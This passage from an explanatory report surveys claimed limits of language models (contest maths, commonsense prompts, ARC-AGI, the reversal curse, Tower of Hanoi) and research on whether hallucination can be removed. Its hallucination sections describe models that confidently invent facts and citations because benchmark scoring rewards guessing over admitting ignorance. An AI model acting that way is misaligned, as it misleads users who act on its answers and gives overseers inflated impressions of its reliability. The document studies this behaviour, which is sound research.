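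Revenue is an exception among economic measures because it grew faster than forecast. Even the optimistic respondents to the AI Digest survey expected only about half of the actual 2025 figure. The survey had given them an old starting value, but Epoch AI calculates that a newer one, with the threefold growth that the higher estimates assumed, would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year. In 2026, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by December, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion by July.

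Revenue measures what customers are willing to pay for AI, but a company may pay for a tool long before the tool changes its output or headcount. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Forecasters have also tended to overestimate progress where a system has to be dependable. In the 2021 contest, progress was slower than expected on only one benchmark, which tested whether a classifier could withstand deliberate attempts to mislead it. In 2025, computer-using agents struggled to find users, much as *AI 2027* had predicted, because they were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. *Hurtling through 2026* gives weak reliability and judgement as the likely reasons no AI has yet organised a wedding, even though many people would pay for one that could.

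## Limits that were declared and what became of them

Some critics have gone beyond low forecasts and named a task that they said language models could not do without a new idea. Anyone can test such a claim by giving the task to a later model, but when the model succeeds, people still disagree about whether its larger size was enough or somebody had found the new idea.

### Contest mathematics

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported that language models solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. University students also tried 20 of the problems, with an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. Larger models were succeeding at most other text-based tasks, but the paper said that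 researchers would probably need "new algorithmic advancements" to make progress on MATH.

The paper reached this conclusion by extending a trend line. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% takes another 26 tenfold increases, which gives roughly the 10^35 parameters that the paper calls impractical. If scores instead follow an S-curve, the same two results imply about 10^19 parameters. That is still tens of millions of times the size of GPT-3, so on this evidence scaling looked hopeless under either assumption.

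Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, describe how they built it from the earlier PaLM model and give MATH scores for each stage:

| Parameters | PaLM | After training on technical text | With majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
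| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The technical text came from scientific papers and from web pages that the researchers processed to keep the formulas. In majority voting, the model solves each problem many times (64 for the largest version) and submits its most common answer. This helps because wrong attempts tend to give different answers, while right ones agree. Minerva had no calculator and could not run programs.

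The smallest Minerva model outscored the largest PaLM before any voting, with about one sixtieth of the parameters, so the right training text mattered more than size. Size still helped, since the largest Minerva scored about twice as high as the smallest. Extending PaLM's three scores on the logarithmic scale suggests that it would have needed between 40 trillion and 150 trillion parameters to reach 40%. That is about 21 orders of magnitude below the 2021 estimate but still far too large to build, so Hendrycks and his colleagues were right that simply enlarging the models of the time was impractical.

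It is harder to say whether the MATH paper was right that new algorithms were needed. The idea of training on mathematical text came partly from the paper itself, which included a collection of exercises that let a model with 0.1 billion parameters match one 130 times larger. But the paper also found that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering, and Minerva always wrote one out. Researchers published chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting only after the MATH paper appeared. These methods were new, but they were simple and did not change the design of the network.

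Researchers have since moved on to harder problems. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries. GPT-5 scored 69.3% on them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.4%.

### Everyday reasoning in GPT-3

Soon after GPT-3 came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that the model had learned how people use words in relation to other words but nothing about the world. They wrote that a hundredfold increase in training data over its predecessor had "helped, but only a bit", and that more data would produce fluency without trustworthiness.

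The researchers printed six failures. In one prompt, somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half. When the researchers reframed the juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose the safe option. They said this was little use, because nobody could know beforehand which wording would work.

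In mid-2022 Scott Alexander tried the same six prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he counted four clear successes and gave half a point for a fifth. The critics, Davis and Marcus (2022), then reran their whole collection and reported in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that successes had risen only from 45% to 50%. They accepted that the new version wandered off the subject less often, but objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could not have detected any deterioration. The older version had correctly answered how many frogs were on a log after two left and three joined, and the newer one got it wrong.

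These results conflict less than they seem to. A model with an even chance on every prompt would get at least four out of six right about a third of the time. The critics' five-point gain could easily be chance too, because with samples of 157 and 80, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18.

The totals are even harder to interpret because of how the critics chose their prompts. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis explain that they designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them on AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, and dropped those it handled well. They called the resulting totals "essentially meaningless". This selection also favours later models, because AI Dungeon would probably have passed some of the prompts it failed if given them again.

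GPT-4 gave a much clearer result. According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 forum post, it correctly answered all 15 prompts that Alexander had used, nine of which came from an earlier article by Marcus about GPT-2. A model with a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts.

Alexander credited the improvement to size, but OpenAI had also trained the newer models to follow instructions, which could fix many of these failures by itself. The original GPT-3 continued text in whatever way was likely, and a likely continuation of an odd story isn't always sensible. Alexander noticed this with a prompt about somebody who leaves their keys in a pub and goes home. The newer GPT-3 put the keys in a purse when it had to finish the story, but answered that they were in the pub when he asked directly. Because the retests changed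 size and training together, they can't show how much each contributed.

Marcus, in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, later accepted that developers had fixed many individual mistakes, but said they had not fixed the cause, a lack of models of how events unfold in the world. Other sceptics wrote new tests, such as the 21 reasoning problems on which Arkoudas (2023) based his doubts in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*. A reader of the forum post replied that if a whole class of problems stays hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark from it that successive models fail. Another defended the critics, arguing that looking for new gaps is the only test available because nobody has an exact definition of human flexibility. Both arguments are reasonable, but only a benchmark would show whether the class as a whole was getting easier.

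### An object on a pushed table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more specific prediction in early 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun thought that no text explained this, because it is too obvious to write down, and that a language model would therefore never learn it, however large it became.

To explain the example, LeCun points out in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas a self-driving system can fail to learn after millions of hours of simulated practice. He attributes the difference to background knowledge, which babies pick up by watching the world before they can do much in it. A driver who understands basic physics doesn't need to go over a cliff to learn that it is dangerous.

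In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to around 10^15 bytes by the age of four. He compares this with 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take 170,000 years to read. By these figures the child has received fifty times as much data, but this exaggerates the child's advantage because most of what the eye receives at one moment repeats what it received the moment before.

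Later chatbots answered the question about the table correctly, so the prediction was wrong. Text contains many descriptions of cups on trays and luggage on trains, and a model can infer from them what happens to things that rest on other things, even if no sentence states the rule. Developers had made these chatbots larger and refined them with human feedback, but they had not added the learning by observation that LeCun said was missing.

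His wider argument has held up better. Describing what happens to an object is much easier than controlling a robot that has to move one, and in 2022 he said that nobody knew how to train a machine properly on video, because any clip could continue in endless ways. He supported prediction as a way of learning, calling filling in missing information "our best shot", but he doubted how much a machine could learn from text alone.

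### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published ARC in 2019 to test whether a machine could learn something unfamiliar from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of small coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. When Chollet helped launch a prize for ARC in June 2024, he argued that scaling up language models would not solve it and that new ideas were needed. GPT-4o scored about 5% on the test.

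In December 2024 a preview of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet acknowledged a real advance, and said nobody could have got this result by giving GPT-4 more compute. He had been right about scaling, but the new idea turned out to be reinforcement learning applied to a language model, which is much closer to the existing approach than many sceptics had expected. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since reached 98%.

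Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, replaced the puzzles with harder ones. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal as well as the rules. Humans can solve every game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

GPT-6 Astra has two scores from the same day in September because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it can remember of earlier moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed. The 37-point difference came from software around the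 model, so only the 62.7% is suitable for comparing Astra with other models.

On the logarithmic scale, the score rose by about one unit a month, both from 0.50% to 30.16% and from there to 62.7%. Three scores, one of them close to zero, can't establish a steady trend, but they can be explained without a sudden leap. It is also unclear from these scores whether the gains came from larger models, more reinforcement learning or practice on similar games.

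### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a failure that seemed unrelated to difficulty. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When it was given the parents it had named correctly and asked for their children, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could answer that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could fail to name her son.

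Famous people appear in far more text than their parents, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers ruled this out as the whole explanation by training models on invented people. When asked who composed Y, a model that had learned "X composed Y" gave X's name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models did no better. The researchers suggested that training on "A is B" changes what the network stores about A without changing what it stores about B.

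The failure affects what a model recalls from training. A model can reverse the statement if both names are in the user's question, so one that looks up the fact with a search engine can often avoid the problem. Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. This greatly improved their answers to reversed questions, but the models were much smaller than the leading ones. The improvement came from a new, if modest, training method, so the original finding that size alone didn't help still stands.

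### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles they could make gradually harder. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length and suggested that current methods might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

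Marcus discusses the results in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, where he says the models solved less than 80% of seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight discs. One of the paper's lead researchers told him that the models failed even when given the algorithm. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he connects these failures with an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it.

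The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves for n discs, which is 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight. A model that solves 80% of the seven-disc puzzles must get about 99.8% of its moves right. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every move, it would still solve about 64% of the eight-disc puzzles. A fall to almost zero therefore needs another explanation, such as the model losing track of the discs as the list of moves grows.

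Alex Lawsen replied that same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that a full solution for a tall tower is longer than the models were allowed to write, and that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also found that models could write a short program that solves a 15-disc tower. His objection about the impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles. His objection about length holds for 15 discs, which take 32,767 moves, but not for 8 discs, which take 255 moves and fit easily into a few thousand tokens.

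Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. They gave it the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and had several copies vote on each move. This suggests that the models could already choose the right move and that the difficulty was in making a long sequence of moves without error. The result doesn't refute Apple's finding about a model that works alone, because outside software divided up the task and kept track of the discs. A child who solves the puzzle also gets some help, since the pegs show where the discs are.

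### Published examples and fresh ones

Marcus has warned against testing models on well-known examples word for word, because these are almost certainly in the training data and a success might reflect memory. One reader of the post about GPT-4 questioned how memory would help, since articles about GPT-3's failures mostly print the wrong answers, and a model that merely copied them should repeat the mistakes. Deliberate training on the critics' questions would be more effective, but nobody in the discussion had evidence that OpenAI had done this.

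The checks on everyday reasoning were informal. Alexander tried a similar example for each of the GPT-2 prompts and saw no sign that the originals had received special treatment. Another reader reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4, which did just as well. Readers also found a new failure, in which GPT-4 misidentified the third word in a sentence.

Lewkowycz and colleagues checked much more thoroughly whether Minerva had memorised its answers. They searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had answered most consistently, and none of the 250 closest matches contained any of them. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and it was not clearly more accurate on the originals. Twenty problems are too few to rule out a small effect. Still, the result is reassuring, because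 accuracy might have slipped a little even without memorising when the originals were chosen from problems the model had already solved.

The Minerva paper reports another weakness in the scores, found by reading the solutions to 100 problems. About 8% of the correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. Minerva's 50.3% therefore overstates the share of problems it solved with sound reasoning, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

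The International Mathematical Olympiad is a stronger test because its organisers set new problems each year. The gold-medal score of 2025 and the full marks of 2026 can't have come from memorised solutions. ARC Prize also keeps its official test puzzles private, which prevents a model from memorising the answers but not from practising on similar puzzles, and OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in o3's training. Such practice is normal for a mathematics contest, but it is a bigger problem for a test of how well a solver copes with unfamiliar puzzles, because it can make that kind of puzzle familiar.

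### Which limits needed a new method

| Declared limit | Reason offered | Later result | What produced it | Was a new method needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) | Scores barely rose with model size | 6.9% to 50.3% in 2022 | Technical text, worked solutions and voting, on a larger model | Yes, but simple ones were enough |
| Everyday reasoning (Marcus and Davis, 2020) | Models learn about words, not the world | All 15 retested prompts right in 2023 | Larger models and training to follow instructions | Unclear, because both changed together |
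| Object on a pushed table (LeCun, 2022) | Text doesn't contain such knowledge | Later chatbots answered correctly | More text, larger models and human feedback | Not learning from observation, as he had claimed |
| ARC-AGI (Chollet, 2019 and 2024) | Scaling doesn't teach models to handle new puzzles | First version: 5% to 98%. Third version: 0.50% to 62.7% (Standard harness) | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; cause less clear for the third version | Yes for the first version |
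| Reversal curse (Berglund and colleagues, 2023) | Training links A to B but not B to A | Large gains in small models | Training on reversed text | Yes, so far |
| Long puzzles (Apple, 2025) | Accuracy collapses beyond a certain length | Much longer towers solved | Programs, or software that divides up the task | Outside tools were enough; unaided success is a separate question |

LeCun's prediction about the table was the clearest failure, because he ruled out success at any scale. Hendrycks and Chollet claimed only that the models of the day would not succeed simply by growing, and both were right. These two cases do not prove that scaling works, because Minerva and o3 had extra training. But both were still language models, so anyone who had expected language models to be replaced would have been wrong in both cases.

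A declared limit can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to how long the failure will last. Hendrycks and his colleagues correctly said that mathematics needed more than scale, but researchers found the necessary methods in little more than a year. The trend line didn't show how hard those methods would be to find. People also remember a declared limit best when somebody breaks it, so these six famous cases can't show how long such limits typically last.

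Models probably improved on MATH and ARC-AGI partly because a computer can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. A computer can also check solutions to the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus and Davis's main complaint was that a user can never fully trust what a model says, and no answer key covers everything a user might ask.

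## Whether hallucination can be removed

Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, or make things up, and users often can't tell when they do. Researchers have published proofs that language models must hallucinate. The proofs are sound, but they hold under narrower conditions than their titles suggest. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was claiming by early 2026 that models no longer hallucinated, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Tests show that they still do.

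### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) studied what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model can learn the rules of addition and apply them to new sums, but it can't learn what this woman ate by reading about other people's lunches.

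Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements about lunches, and 500 of them appear exactly once. The share of statements seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. About half of further lunch statements should therefore be new, so a model that predicts text well has to assign about half of its probability to lunches it has never read about. It can't tell which of these lunches took place, and false combinations of person, dish, restaurant and day vastly outnumber true ones, so about half of the lunch statements it generates will be made up.

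Kalai and Vempala's general result has this form:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − two small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training text grows and as false statements outnumber true ones by a wider margin. Miscalibration here is the gap between how often the model generates statements and how often they occur in real text. It differs from the calibration of stated confidence. A chatbot that refuses to discuss lunches is badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, but the answers it gives with 90% confidence may still be right 90% of the time.

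The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so a model trained on real text may do worse. Kalai and Vempala also point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears only once however large the collection grows, because new text brings new rare facts. A forecaster therefore can't assume that scale alone will reduce this kind of error.

The theorem does not cover other kinds of hallucination, and nothing in the mathematics prevents developers from eliminating them. Most published articles appear in many reference lists, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent titles. There is also no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, or in summaries of a document that the user supplies, since a program could in principle check the summary against the document. Models still make these mistakes, and newer models don't always make fewer. *Gemini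 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 hallucinated in 7% of simple summaries on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, compared with 3.3% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Generating answers and judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to more kinds of error by comparing two jobs. One is to generate a true statement. The other is to judge whether a given statement is true, on a test where half the statements are true and half are plausible errors. To turn a language model into a judge, they count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They then proved that:

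generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ is miscalibration, which is usually small in a base model (one that has only learned to predict text). For a birthday, V/E is 2/364, because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid and the other 364 dates are wrong. A well-calibrated base model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore generate false ones at least 19% of the time.

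The factor of two arises because half the statements in the test are true and half are false. If the model wrongly accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes generate it. If it wrongly rejects a true statement, it gives that statement too little probability, and most of the missing probability goes to false statements. Both kinds of mistake add to the errors the model generates, but each can occur on only half the test, so the judging error is only half the sum of their rates.

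Rare facts are a special case, because nobody can judge a birthday they have no information about. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts a correction for chance that matters more when the training set is small, so the guaranteed minimum is only about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that gets the error down to about 20% while staying calibrated, so no one could prove a much higher minimum.

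Some errors arise because a model is badly suited to a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Better training removed this error, which was unrelated to rare facts.

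Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a list of stored answers could answer the questions it covers, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinate. The theorem doesn't apply to this program because it would predict ordinary text very poorly. Chatbots, which receive further training, lie somewhere between this program and a base model.

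### Why guessing pays

In another of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers score models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

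Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It can expect 70 points if it guesses and 60 if it admits that it doesn't know, so admitting it makes the model look weaker.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

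p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model therefore gains from answering only when its confidence is above the threshold.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model should therefore answer at 80% confidence, where its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and abstain at 70%, where it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. In the example of 100 questions, the model that guesses now scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, while the one that abstains still scores 60.

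The proposal is to change the scoring of the benchmarks that companies already compete on. A separate test for hallucination would do less, because a company could do badly on it and still lead on all the other benchmarks. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model that finds nothing useful can still raise its score by guessing.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one under each scoring rule, and compare how often they make things up. Developers also have customers to satisfy, so benchmarks are only one influence on them.

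### Proofs that every model must err

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much broader claim that every possible language model hallucinates, whatever its design or training. Their proof uses diagonalisation. They start with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions, then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question.

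A small change makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions. If the right answer to each question n differs from the answers of the first n models, then model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every question after it.

The proof is valid, but it depends on correct answers designed to contradict the models. It gives no reason to think that questions about medicine or law have such answers. Xu and colleagues also allow only one correct output for each question and count everything else as hallucination, even an honest "I don't know."

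*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because an infinite set of events can be extremely rare. If you toss a coin until it lands heads, you might need 21 tosses, or 22, or any larger number. There are infinitely many ways to need more than 20 tosses, but the chance that any of them happens is only about one in a million.

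Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that every model errs on infinitely many inputs, but show that developers can make the probability of a hallucination as small as they like with enough accurate training examples drawn from the same source as users' questions. The result holds whatever the correct answers are.

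The theorem's method is impractical. It relies on a program that memorises the training answers and returns a blank for any question it hasn't seen, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For questions of up to 20 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, the formula requires more than 10^30 examples. Suzuki and colleagues present the program as a tool for the proof. They aimed to show that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the data or the training method is at fault, and developers can work on both.

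### Errors that compound with length

Yann LeCun argues that any language model will go wrong if it writes for long enough, because it writes one token at a time. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1%, that probability is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and less than 1% for 5,000.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct them. Both assumptions are weak. If a model corrected nine out of ten of its errors, e would in effect fall to 0.01%, and an answer of 1,000 tokens would stay correct 90% of the time instead of 37%. Reasoning models do go back over their work, and the system that solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi made more than a million moves without a mistake, though with help from outside software.

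Kalai and Vempala add that writing one token at a time is not in itself a statistical cause of error, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can also be written as probabilities for each next token. They allow that limits on computation could still cause errors, for example if a model begins a sentence that it has no truthful way to finish.

Some evidence suggests that errors persist through a conversation. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), models answered a question and then two follow-up questions, citing a source for each factual claim. Hallucination became more common in later answers, and the models reused between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answer, treating them as correct.

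Other results from the same study don't fit LeCun's formula. In programming conversations, hallucination became less common in later answers, probably because the questions became narrower. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of its claims with reasoning switched off and 25.7% with reasoning set to high. A model writes far more tokens when it reasons at length, so if errors simply accumulated, the rate should have gone up. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting, so longer reasoning didn't always lower the rate, but it didn't raise it either.

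### Tests on hard questions

More capable models don't always hallucinate less. A model that attempts more questions can give more right answers and more wrong ones. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than o1, the reasoning model before it, on PersonQA, a test made up of questions about people. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the questions. OpenAI tested five reasoning models, including o3, on long answers about well-documented subjects with web browsing on, and their average hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%. HalluHard's questions are much harder. They cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and many concern details that rarely appear in training data.

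Fan and colleagues checked the answers with an automated judge that looks up the cited sources and reads them, including PDF files. For programming, it looks for software packages and functions that don't exist. The table gives hallucination rates for some of the strongest models:

| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 64.8% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
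| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |

These figures, including the 60% for Claude Opus 4.5, count even true claims as hallucinations if the cited source doesn't support them. Without web search, a model also has to cite sources from memory, which most people couldn't do. In programming, one invented function makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. The judge agreed with human checkers on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two human checkers agreed with each other on 92.5%. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

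Web search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus did slightly worse with search on programming, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law. Search was best at preventing invented references. On research questions, it reduced the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share that misreported what the source contained fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

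Some of this may be easy to fix. The models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available only as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopedias, which may explain part of Opus's lead.

Newer and larger models did better within each family. Without extended reasoning, the average rate was 85.1% for the smallest version of GPT-5, 75.9% for the middle one and 71.8% for the largest. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's rate was 11 points lower than that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Reasoning made almost no difference to DeepSeek's models, whose rates were 75.8% for the ordinary version and 76.8% for the reasoning one.

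Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to find out when they abstain. Some questions were about invented artworks and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones. The models often abstained on the invented subjects but tended to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that the training data contains just enough about an obscure subject to make a guess worthwhile. That fits the account of Kalai and colleagues, in which rare facts are the hardest to get right and scoring rewards guessing.

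Newer models have not done better on every test. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against a reference world in which the right answers are known. On its hardest tasks, which the researchers selected because many models failed them, o3 hallucinated 15.5% of the time and GPT-5.5, released about a year later, 17.1%. The gap is too small to show that GPT-5.5 is worse, but there was no visible improvement on these tasks in a year when models progressed rapidly on other benchmarks.

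### Wrong answers and abstentions

A test of hallucination has to separate a lack of knowledge from a willingness to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It was written for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50%, since a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, although Kalai and colleagues also tell the model the rule.

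Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, answering 57% of questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis. The website Live in the Future gives the model's hallucination rate as 86%. That is 86% of the 43% of questions it didn't get right, so it answered about 37% of all the questions wrong. The remaining 6% were abstentions or partial answers.

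GPT-5.5 therefore gave about 0.65 wrong answers for each right one. Live in the Future gives 1.51 because it divides 86% by 57%, which are percentages of different sets of questions. The correct ratio is still poor: GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its rivals, but when it failed to answer correctly, it almost always gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

A low hallucination rate isn't necessarily impressive either. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate in June 2026 was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that refused every question would score 0%, so the rate is useful only together with the share of right answers.

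Two Google models show how quickly the rate of guessing can change. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. By March 2026 Artificial Analysis listed it as answering 56% of questions correctly and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55%. A score of 13 means that Gemini 3 Pro got roughly 40% of the questions wrong, so it rarely abstained. Live in the Future gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a hallucination rate of 50%, which means it got about 22% wrong. If that rate is right, Google nearly halved the number of wrong answers without increasing the number of correct ones.

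In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version of the benchmark without the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it for that reason alone, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists the lowest hallucination rates at the start of November as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both on the High setting. Voss later reported 4.2% for Carbon without naming a setting. This doesn't match the 11% for Carbon on High, but it may be a result for a different setting.

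In the new version, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, 54. That score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and just under 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 37%. Claude Fable 5.1, on its Max setting, got the most questions right, 68%, but its overall score was 46. It must therefore have got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%.

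Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude Fable 5.1 gives 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Someone who wants ideas to check might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, while someone who plans to act on the answers without checking them should prefer Carbon. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, as it does with a threshold of 75%, Carbon would score about 45 points with the same answers and Claude Fable 5.1 only 2.

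Carbon's result is unlikely to come from memorised questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

### Fewer errors, honest abstention and no errors at all

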